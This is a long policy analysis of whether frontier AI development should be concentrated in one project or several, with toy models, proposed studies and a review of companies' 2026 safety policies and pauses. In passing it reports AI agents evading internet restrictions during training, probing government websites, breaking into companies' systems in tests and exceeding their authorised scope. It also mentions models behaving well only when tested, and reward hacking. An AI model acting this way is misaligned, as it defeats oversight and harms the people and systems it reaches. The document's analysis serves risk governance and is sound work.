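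Suppose that under a competent government the expected harm is 5 points with one project and 6 with several, while under an incompetent government it is 30 with one project and 20 with several. Merging the projects is then better only if the government is more than about 91 percent likely to be competent. If several badly regulated companies would cause 40 points of harm instead of 20, merging is better however competent the government is. The choice depends mostly on which arrangement would do more harm under an incompetent government, and people who fear a coup will judge that differently from people who fear a reckless race.

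A reader of Forethought's note suggests improving both the single project and the separate companies, for example by finding ways to prevent secret loyalties, instead of arguing over which to choose. The reader argues that the president and a few advisers would probably decide whether to merge the companies, but would leave much of the design to officials who are easier to reach and have more time to listen.

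### Would the industry shrink to one project anyway?

Some supporters of centralisation think it will happen whatever anyone does, and that governments should therefore start designing a good version now. One reason they expect it is that training a frontier model may become so expensive that fewer companies can pay for it.

High costs alone don't lead to a monopoly, however. Suppose training costs $100 billion and AGI would bring in $250 billion. Two developers could split the revenue and each make a profit on $125 billion. A third would reduce each share to about $83 billion, so all three would lose money. Forethought makes this argument about two projects. The argument assumes that competition leaves total revenue unchanged, but two developers would probably cut their prices to win customers. If that reduced total revenue below $200 billion, only one developer could make a profit.

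The government might also want control for national security, but it could get a good deal of it through contracts and partnerships, as it does with weapons manufacturers, without merging the companies. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies. Hadshar and Davidson therefore consider a single project plausible but not inevitable.

### Designs between one project and several

Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. One proposal in Forethought's note would give a single project a monopoly on pre-training and safety tests, but forbid it from selling anything to the public. Several private companies would adapt its models and compete to sell them. In principle, this would end the Western race to pre-train larger models while still giving customers a choice of suppliers.

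The project would still have the strongest models before anyone else, and outsiders would need some way to check that it wasn't using them for its own purposes. Developers also add a lot of capability after pre-training, so the private companies might race at that stage. If any of them carelessly removed a model's safeguards, criminals would go to that company.

*AI centralization and the One Ring* describes another weakness in a similar arrangement. A project that licenses its models to everyone on equal terms can stop doing so. The companies that sell its models would then have nothing to sell, so they are a much weaker check on the project than developers that can train their own.

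Another approach is to keep several developers but require each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system. This could prevent a race without giving any one organisation control of all the best models. It would work only if the body could detect unauthorised training and resist pressure from the developers.

A government could also limit how far one developer gets ahead. One of Forethought's suggestions is to require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Effective computing power accounts for better algorithms as well as the amount of hardware. If it grew tenfold each year, rivals could always buy a model about a year behind the best.

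That rule might also weaken the race by reducing the advantage of being first. But rivals that could buy a recent model would have less reason to build their own, and every sale would create another copy that someone could steal.

### MacAskill's international project

One country might be less able to abuse a single project if other countries shared control of it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that several countries founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. He believes most of the benefit would come from combining a monopoly on AGI, to allow time for safety, with limits that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

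The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would found the project with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to build its models. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access, a share of the equity and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty.

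The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could therefore block a major decision, even one the United States wanted. The United States could block one alone, because the other eight couldn't reach two thirds of the votes without it.

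MacAskill adds physical safeguards because voting rules wouldn't stop a government willing to break them. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two thirds of the founders.

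These measures are more convincing than a promise to respect a board, but they work only if the host country can't disable them. A government that had secretly copied the complete weights could run them elsewhere. If each country could use its kill switch alone, one mistaken or hostile leader could stop the whole project.

MacAskill wants the project to train models three or ten times larger than anyone otherwise would, even though AGI would then arrive sooner. He would accept less time before AGI in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project pause and resume when necessary. This version should be much less attractive to anyone who supports a merger because it would slow AI down.

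Other countries might persuade the United States to join by sharing the cost and guaranteeing its supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. MacAskill concedes that such threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. China seems less likely to agree, since it would have to accept a monopoly in which its main rival had most of the votes. If China refused and continued alone, the project would have at best a large lead rather than a monopoly.

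MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but he worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power compared with well-regulated private companies. *AI centralization and the One Ring* adds that even a large coalition would lack legitimacy without the support of its citizens, who might have little time to give it if AI were advancing quickly.

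A project that included both the United States and China from the start would address the race more directly. American law can restrain American companies but not Chinese ones, so merging American developers with Chinese ones would gain more than merging American developers with each other. But commenters on Forethought's note doubt that the two governments would agree, and one expects that spies would pass everything the shared project learned to secret national projects.

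### Is there a best number of developers?

If more developers increase the danger of racing and fewer increase the danger of concentrated power, the safest number may be somewhere in the middle. In a later discussion of Forethought's note, one of its authors wrote that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

The table below uses invented figures to illustrate how that could happen. Race harm, which here includes accidents and misuse, rises by 1 point with each developer after the first. Power harm is 16 points divided by the number of developers. The last two columns give power harm a quarter and four times its normal weight, respectively.

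| Developers | Race harm | Power harm | Total | Total, power counts a quarter | Total, power counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 4.0 | 64 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 3.0 | 33 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4.0 | 19 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 15.3 | 19 |

With equal weights, four developers are best. When power counts a quarter as much, the total is 4 with one developer and 3 with two, so two are best. When power counts four times as much, eight are best. In general, if each extra developer adds c points of race harm, power harm is b divided by the number of developers, and w is the weight on power, the total is lowest at:

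best number = √(wb / c)

The best number of developers grows with the square root of the weight given to power concentration, so the weight has to quadruple for the number to double. Two people who disagree moderately about how much power concentration matters could therefore still want similar numbers of developers.

However, whether a middle number of developers is best depends on how quickly each harm changes as developers are added. Suppose that race harm is 0 with one developer, 10 with two, 14 with four and 15 with eight or sixteen, while power harm stays as it was. With equal weights, the totals are then 16, 18, 18, 17 and 16, so the middle is worst. If power harm counts slightly less, one developer is best, and if it counts slightly more, sixteen are best, so a small disagreement about values would lead to opposite policies.

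Both patterns are plausible. If each developer has a small, independent chance of causing an accident, each added developer raises the total risk by almost the same amount, as in the first example. Racing is more like the second example in Gan's model, where the risk of catastrophe rises from 6 percent with one developer to 53 percent with two and 75 percent with three. Anyone who accepted those figures would have to fear concentrated power very strongly to prefer two developers to one.

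But those figures count every developer in the race, including foreign ones. If China had one project as capable as the West's, merging all the Western developers would still leave two developers in the race, and keeping a second Western project would add 22 percentage points of risk rather than 47. The stronger the foreign competition, the less a Western merger reduces this risk, and the easier it is to justify a second Western project as protection against a coup.

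The number of developers is also a poor measure of how widely power is spread unless they are similarly capable. Two weak companies can't do much to restrain a third that is years ahead. Yet in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is most dangerous when the leaders know they are nearly level, so the similar capability that best divides power also gives developers the strongest reason to skimp on safety. A shared limit on pace would ease that conflict, because developers could stay level without having to hurry.

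## What each view predicts, and why the effect is hard to isolate

The best number of developers depends on how much danger each one adds, which nobody has measured. But the four rival claims about the binding constraint predict different things, so some events could help decide between them. The table shows what a supporter of each claim would expect, starting from today's industry. "Care" means testing and other precautions.

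| Event | Too many developers | Too few developers | Another variable | No single variable | Do all four agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong developer enters | Care falls sharply | Scrutiny grows and power spreads | Care hardly changes unless the prize or the rules change too | Care falls most where rules are weak | No |
| Two leading developers merge | Care rises sharply | Scrutiny shrinks and power concentrates | Care hardly changes | Care rises only if rules are also good | No |
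| The leader's lead widens | The leader can afford more care | The same, but others find it harder to restrain | The leader can afford more care | The leader can afford more care | **Yes, about care** |
| A common rule arrives and the number stays the same | A small gain, because companies race over whatever the rule leaves open | Care may improve, but power stays concentrated | A large gain, if rules are the variable | A gain that depends on knowledge and enforcement | No |
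| Developers in the same market differ in care | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | **Yes** |

The two rows marked "yes" cannot settle the argument. A company with a long lead can stop to test and still finish first, whatever else limits safety. Developers in the same market face about the same number of competitors, so that number can't explain why one is more careful than another. Gray Swan's reward hacking rates, which ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 percent, are compatible with all four claims.

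The first row does little to distinguish the views, because almost everyone expects developers to hurry somewhat after a strong newcomer arrives, including people who blame the size of the prize. They disagree about how much developers would hurry, and about whether an equally good model from an old rival would have had the same effect. Someone who thinks technical difficulty is the real constraint on safety would expect little change in any row, but would expect safety to jump after a research breakthrough.

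### Everything grew at once

The OECD's count of language model developers rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026. Over the same period, AI became much more capable, investors put in far more money, and the public paid more attention. If accidents also became more common, any of these changes could be the reason. More attention can also raise the number of recorded accidents even if the actual number stays the same. An editor at the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI, told TIME that the rise in its entries partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

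The prize causes a harder problem because it both attracts new companies and gives every company a reason to hurry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize grows from $100 billion to $800 billion while the number of developers grows from three to nine. Suppose also that each extra $100 billion shortens testing by a week and each extra developer shortens it by a quarter of a week. Testing then falls by 8.5 weeks, 7 because of the prize and 1.5 because of the new developers. Someone who compared only the number of developers with the testing time would attribute 1.4 weeks to each new developer, almost six times the true effect.

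Researchers could correct for the size of the prize if they knew it, but the relevant size is how much companies expect to win, which is private. Researchers also have few cases to compare, since no period has had both a prize like today's and only three developers.

In Gan's model, either explanation can account for the same speed-up. The hurdle for another month of delay rises from 8.3 to 10.6 percent when a fourth developer joins. It would also rise to 10.6 percent if there were still three developers but a head start counted about a third more towards winning. An observer who saw only that companies had sped up could not tell which change was responsible.

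Safety can also affect companies' leads and the number of developers. If careful companies tend to have long leads, those leads may allow them to be careful. But a company might have gained its lead by skipping tests, which would make long leads look dangerous. A serious accident could also reduce the number of developers by bankrupting one or prompting a government to close it.

### Measuring safety without counting catastrophes

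Catastrophes are too rare for us to measure the effect by counting them. Suppose the yearly risk were 2 percent with three developers and 4 percent with ten. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 82 percent with three developers and 66 percent with ten, so a decade without one would barely help to tell the two risks apart. It would take about 112 years without a catastrophe for that record to be ten times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

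Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data. Researchers therefore use proxies for safety, any of which can mislead.

Testing time is an ambiguous measure of safety. It can fall because a company tests less thoroughly or because it has automated its tests. It can also rise without making anyone safer, if a model recognises the tests and behaves well only during them.

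The share of resources that a company spends on safety has a similar weakness, since it measures effort rather than results. Gan assumes that quadrupling this share makes a developer learn only one and a half times as fast. Companies also choose what to label as safety. Work that makes a chatbot follow instructions could count as safety or as product development, and a company under public pressure has a reason to call it safety.

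Even a visible delay is hard to interpret, because a company may postpone a release after a test goes badly or because it has run out of chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve everybody who wanted the model, so that pause was not a sign of caution.

Incident counts look more objective, but they depend on more than how often systems fail. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reports double in a year, systems may be failing more often, or people may be reporting failures more fully, detecting them better or using AI twice as much.

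The error can be very large. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 range came from only 12 database entries. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three combined many cases, including one that drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. One company's decision to publish a figure can therefore outweigh everything else in the count.

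Self-driving cars allow a direct check, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with 75 incidents the database had gathered from the news over more than ten years. They used each source to judge when accidents were rare, spreading or under control. The two sets of judgments agreed barely more often than chance, scoring 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Abraham and colleagues add that experts who read the same news data noticed shifts the statistics had missed.

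### Studies that could separate the views

Four kinds of study would avoid some of these problems. At most one result in each row of the table can be true, so a result that supports one view counts against the other three. In the table, "another variable" means the prize or common rules.

| Study | For "too many" | For "too few" | For "another variable" | For "no single variable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
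| Reactions to unexpected releases | Testing shrinks after a newcomer's release, but not after an equally good one from an old rival | Testing grows after a newcomer's release | Testing shrinks equally after both | Testing shrinks after a newcomer's release only where rules are weak |
| Developers more and less exposed to a new rival | The exposed ones cut more testing, whatever the rules | The exposed ones test more | Exposure makes no difference | The exposed ones cut more only where rules are weak |
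| Experiments with different numbers of players | More players take more risk at every prize | More players take less risk | Risk follows the prize and ignores the number | Extra players add risk only under some conditions |
| Incidents per hour of use | The rate rises when developers enter, whatever the rules | The rate falls when developers enter | The rate follows the rules and ignores the number | The rate rises with entry only where rules are weak |

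All four measure care or accidents, so they can test whether more developers would scrutinise one another better. Testing the fear that too few developers would hold too much power requires other evidence, such as who can use the best systems and on what terms.

An event study compares what happened just before and just after a surprise, such as an unexpected model release. The release has to be unexpected because companies that saw a rival's model coming would already have reacted. Economists do this with share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), for example, looks at a few trading days around each of 29 major model releases. To study safety this way, a researcher would need the testing schedule each company had planned before the surprise and the schedule it actually followed.

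*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that American companies answered Kimi K3 with rapid product releases. The companies may have tested less, or they may have had finished models ready to announce. Share prices move within hours, but a change in testing may take months to show. The lead on Epoch AI's index has typically changed hands every seven weeks, so the next surprise has often arrived before the reaction to the last one is visible.

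A new rival rarely threatens every company equally, which makes it possible to study the rival's effect by comparing more exposed companies with less exposed ones. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) makes a similar comparison among people who search for flaws in companies' code. Project Glasswing gave selected companies access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Once those companies began finding flaws in their own code, the outside researchers who searched the same code had a new competitor. The study compares these researchers according to how much they had worked on that code.

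The same method would work for developers. Suppose a newcomer releases an excellent coding model. A company that earns most of its money from programmers then cuts testing from ten weeks to seven, while one that sells mainly to hospitals cuts it from ten to nine. A general rise in investment, or something else that affected both companies, may explain one week of the first company's cut. The other two weeks are the best estimate of the newcomer's effect. That estimate would be too low if the newcomer also led the hospital supplier to cut testing, and too high if the coding market had suddenly become more valuable. With only about nine companies at or near the frontier, one unusual company could also determine the result.

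**Experiments on the number of players.** In a laboratory, researchers can change the number of competitors while keeping the prize the same, which isn't possible with historical cases. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared groups of two and eight. Each player chose how many of 100 boxes to open. Players collected more green chips by opening more boxes, but one box hid a red chip that destroyed all their green chips and carried a small fine. The prize was always 1,000 units of the experiment's currency. In one version each green chip worked like a lottery ticket, and in the other the player with the most chips won.

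| Who wins | Players | Boxes opened in theory | Boxes opened in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among the chips | 2 | 25 | 36 |
| Lottery among the chips | 8 | 38 | 35 |
| Whoever has most chips | 2 | 45 | 38 |
| Whoever has most chips | 8 | 61 | 51 |

Adding players made people more reckless only when a small advantage decided the contest. With eight players and a prize for the highest score, the average player accepted about a 51 percent chance of losing everything. In the lottery, the number of players made no detectable difference, although theory had predicted one. This result belongs in the last column of the previous table. However, it is based on only six groups of eight players in each version, and a player's failure hurt nobody else.

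Theory also predicted that the first few rivals would matter most. When the highest score wins, adding a third player should raise the average by six boxes, while adding a tenth should raise it by less than one. Spadoni and Potters tested only contests with two and eight players, so the experiment can't show whether real players behave this way.

Other experiments have mixed results. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) found that people took significantly less risk in smaller tournaments, but also when they could no longer see what the previous winner had done. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* studies effort rather than risk, and finds that more competitors can make people try harder or less hard, depending on how luck affects the outcome. For a better test of AI development, researchers could repeat the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*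 with two, four and eight players, and let one player's failure ruin everyone.

Suppose the number of developers doubles from three to six, reported incidents rise from 30 to 90, and use rises from 10 million hours to 60 million. The number of incidents has tripled, but the rate has halved, from 3 per million hours to 1.5. The rate is the better guide to how careful developers are, but the total still matters because the public is affected by all the incidents.

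The choice of denominator can change the measured rate of harm. Santoro shows that a hospital could divide the same number of harms by the number of AI outputs, AI-assisted decisions by doctors, or patient visits, and get three different rates. For AI agents, hours of unsupervised work seem a reasonable denominator to start with. The six breaches that Anthropic found in its security tests come to about four in every 100,000 runs. But a run without internet access could not have breached anything, so the useful denominator is runs that had access.

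Existing laws won't supply such figures. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reporting laws in California and New York cover only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and don't require publication. European reports go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine them. Until that changes, trends in reported incidents may be more reliable than totals. If a company always reports half its incidents, its reports still show the correct percentage change from year to year. Trends don't help with a newcomer, which has no earlier record, and they are misleading if a new rival makes existing companies more secretive.

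### How far one event should change a reader's mind

Suppose a strong newcomer enters, and the leading company releases its next model three weeks early. Bayes' rule shows how much this should change one's belief in each of the four views. The new belief in a view is the prior belief multiplied by the chance of the event if that view were true, divided by the sum of these products for all four views. The calculation requires that exactly one view be true, so it helps to specify the harm first. This example covers accidents and misuse but not power, and all its numbers are illustrative.

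| View | Belief before | Chance of the event if the view is true | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many developers | 30% | 60% | 0.18 | 35% |
| Too few developers | 20% | 40% | 0.08 | 16% |
| Another variable | 30% | 50% | 0.15 | 29% |
| No single variable | 20% | 50% | 0.10 | 20% |

Belief in "too many" rises by only five percentage points, because an early release would be fairly likely under any of the views. A well-designed comparison would change the reader's belief more. Suppose a study finds that companies cut testing after a newcomer's release but not after equally good releases by old rivals. If the chance of this result is 50 percent under "too many", 5 percent under "too few", 10 percent under "another variable" and 15 percent under "no single variable", the same reader's belief in "too many" would rise from 30 to 68 percent.

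Several weak signs can add up to stronger evidence, but only if they are independent. If five companies released early and a reader treated these as five independent events, the reader's belief in "too many" would rise to 57 percent. But if all five were reacting to the same newcomer in the same month, with the same investors watching, their releases are much closer to one event.

Nobody can say exactly what the probabilities in such a table should be. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* acknowledges this problem with using Bayes' rule this way, but recommends the exercise partly because it shows where people disagree. For example, a second reader might think an early release had only a 20 percent chance under each of the other three views. The same event would then raise that reader's confidence in the remaining view from 30 to 56 percent. The two readers disagree about how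 often the leader would have released early anyway, and they could check how often it did so when no newcomer had appeared.

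## What AI companies have done under competition

For now, the best evidence about real developers is their safety policies and what they did in 2026. The policies support the worry about competition, because OpenAI and Anthropic each allowed themselves to be less cautious if a rival was careless or close behind. But both later paused training or held back models while facing about as many rivals as before.

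### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's plan for handling dangerous capabilities, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model that could create a new kind of threat is "Critical" and needs safeguards during development as well.

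One clause lets OpenAI loosen these rules if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this, and it must meet three conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change
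- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim

The argument for the clause is that OpenAI's caution prevents less harm once a rival's unsafe model exists. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, since an attacker who can already use the rival's model gains little from OpenAI's. It is much less reasonable for accidents, because OpenAI's system could go wrong regardless of what others had released. If OpenAI applied the first condition strictly, it could rarely loosen its precautions against loss of control.

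The third condition could let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60 percent, OpenAI could go down to 61 percent and still be more protective. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one would in effect set the minimum for all of them, as under the weakest-link rule. The number of developers would therefore matter even without a race.

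Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The clause is evidence that OpenAI wanted the option to react to a rival, but not that it has ever lowered a safeguard for that reason.

The clause may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August, after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

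Anthropic has a comparable document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 3.0, from February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI's clause depends on how careful a rival is, while Anthropic's condition depends only on the gap between Anthropic and its nearest rival. The top companies are so evenly matched that Anthropic can seldom count on a significant lead, and removing a weak competitor wouldn't change that.

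The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In its framework, OpenAI gives an explanation that doesn't mention rivals. It says it was releasing models more often, partly because new reasoning methods could add capabilities with less training, and wanted automated tests that could keep up. Competition may be one reason for the more frequent releases, but shorter reviews alone can't show how much it mattered.

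Some changes to safety policies have little to do with rivals. OpenAI's 2025 framework stopped covering persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate voters. OpenAI said that this risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

### Why companies held back in 2026

Most of the restraint in 2026 followed accidents. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic, which had just discovered breaches of its own, halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

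OpenAI paused again in September. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models to work on safety and security. Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training, while Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

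OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra and slowed its releases, which it confirmed in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests. This suggests that a bad test result can stop a release even when rivals are close. But by November a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was second on Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI may have fixed the fault by then, or it may have accepted more risk.

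Meta's case is less clear. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. One of Meta's models had been involved in the accidents during Irregular's tests, and this may have contributed to the delay.

Accidents also bring the threat of lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, so a company that pauses after one may be responding to any of these. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines why such pressures might be too weak. A company can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets, so it has less reason to fear lawsuits. An AI accident comparable to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would also damage the whole industry's reputation, and the company responsible would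 bear only part of that damage. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that a well-designed insurance requirement could make developers more careful.

Liability for the 2026 breaches was probably a minor reason for the pauses, since the damage was limited. The companies seem more likely to have feared a much larger accident, or the laws that might follow it. OpenAI was also adapting its practices to new rules in California and the European Union, though the companies presented the pauses as their own decisions.

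A comfortable lead better explains Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

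On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

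Neither an accident nor a comfortable lead explains Anthropic's decision well, and the decision shows more restraint than the company's February policy would suggest. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

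Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. But in October, the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing. False statements in such documents carry legal risks, so the delay was probably real, whatever the motive.

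Anthropic may have had commercial motives too. It had listed its shares eleven days before the announcement and raised $81 billion. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day. But according to Tech Trenches, many index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

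The number of leading developers barely changed during these months, so it can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic became more cautious. It could still have affected how long they were willing to wait. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, that its September pause had hurt its competitive position. It might have paused longer if it had been further ahead, or if it had known that its rivals would pause too.

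### How much did the pauses slow development?

Anthropic's delay was small compared with its recent acceleration. Some weeks earlier, the evaluator METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it would have at the old rate.

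Amodei also acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up some of the lost time. A developer's computing power keeps growing while it waits, too. In Gan's model, a developer that halves the share of its computing power spent on capability research lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.1, because it has more computing power by the time it reaches each later stage.

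The same calculation applies to OpenAI's monitoring of its models, which Constantin reports adds about 20 percent to the company's computing costs. If a developer made room for such monitoring by cutting capability research by a fifth, from 50 to 40 percent of its computing power, Gan's formula gives a takeoff of about 19.3 months. The monitoring would lengthen takeoff by a much smaller percentage than it increases computing use, which makes it easier to sustain under competition.

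A pause in training also leaves existing systems in use. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a dangerous system stays dangerous until safety research catches up. The pauses of 2026 gave researchers more time before the next model, but did much less to reduce the risk from models that customers already had.

### Different companies, same market

The table compares what four companies did in the autumn of 2026. The details about Google's releases come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals.

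| Company | Restraint | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed pre-training and held back some newer models from general release | Opus 5.5 in September, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November |
| OpenAI | Paused work on its most capable models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra by November |
| Google | No similar pause reported | Four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
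| Meta | Delayed a Muse model | Muse Wonder by November |

A company can stop training its next model and still sell the ones it has finished, so the pauses cost less revenue than they might seem to. An accident also doesn't always lead to a pause. Google kept releasing new models after its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during Irregular's tests.

It isn't clear whether Google took advantage of its rivals' caution. It had probably begun most of this work before they paused, and its releases might have come out on the same dates anyway. If Google starts its next large training run earlier than planned while Anthropic waits, that would be better evidence that one company's restraint encourages another to speed up.

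### What experts believe about competition

Many experts consider racing one of the most serious dangers from AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, they could read one another's anonymous reasons and change their ratings.

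Experts in one study rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating. The study defined this risk as a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if current practices continued. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe.

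The experts also considered a future with practical safety measures. Five risks, including power centralisation, still had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance from competitive dynamics was 10 percent or less, so the experts expected the measures to lower that danger by about 40 percent or more. People who worry about having too few developers could cite this result, though it doesn't directly compare a large industry with a small one.

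Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. The risks also overlap. A race might lead a company to release a model that helps someone build a weapon, and an expert could count the harm under any of several headings.

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, although most such efforts were voluntary. Competition evidently hasn't stopped companies from making written commitments. But these documents include policies like OpenAI's, with its clause about rivals, and counting them doesn't show whether companies follow them.

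### Attempts to slow down together

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed it as a promise the company would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. A conditional pledge still has some value, because it assures rivals that they wouldn't be slowing down alone. It becomes less useful as the number of rivals grows. If each rival independently had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, two rivals would both agree 64 percent of the time, but nine would all agree only 13 percent of the time.

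In September Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI development should slow down enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rival developers soon voiced support, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to one of the essay's proposals, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman promised the same. Neither promise limited how fast the companies could develop AI.

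*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than 1,300 computer scientists, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Only five of the nine developers listed at the start of this report signed it, and none of the Chinese developers did.

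Amodei presented his November essay as a sequel to the first, and this time he asked Congress for a law, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before they use a model internally and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and a regulator could block one that was too dangerous.

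Amodei also proposed limiting how soon developers can use new AI systems to help build their successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, though it exempts safety work. He wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait.

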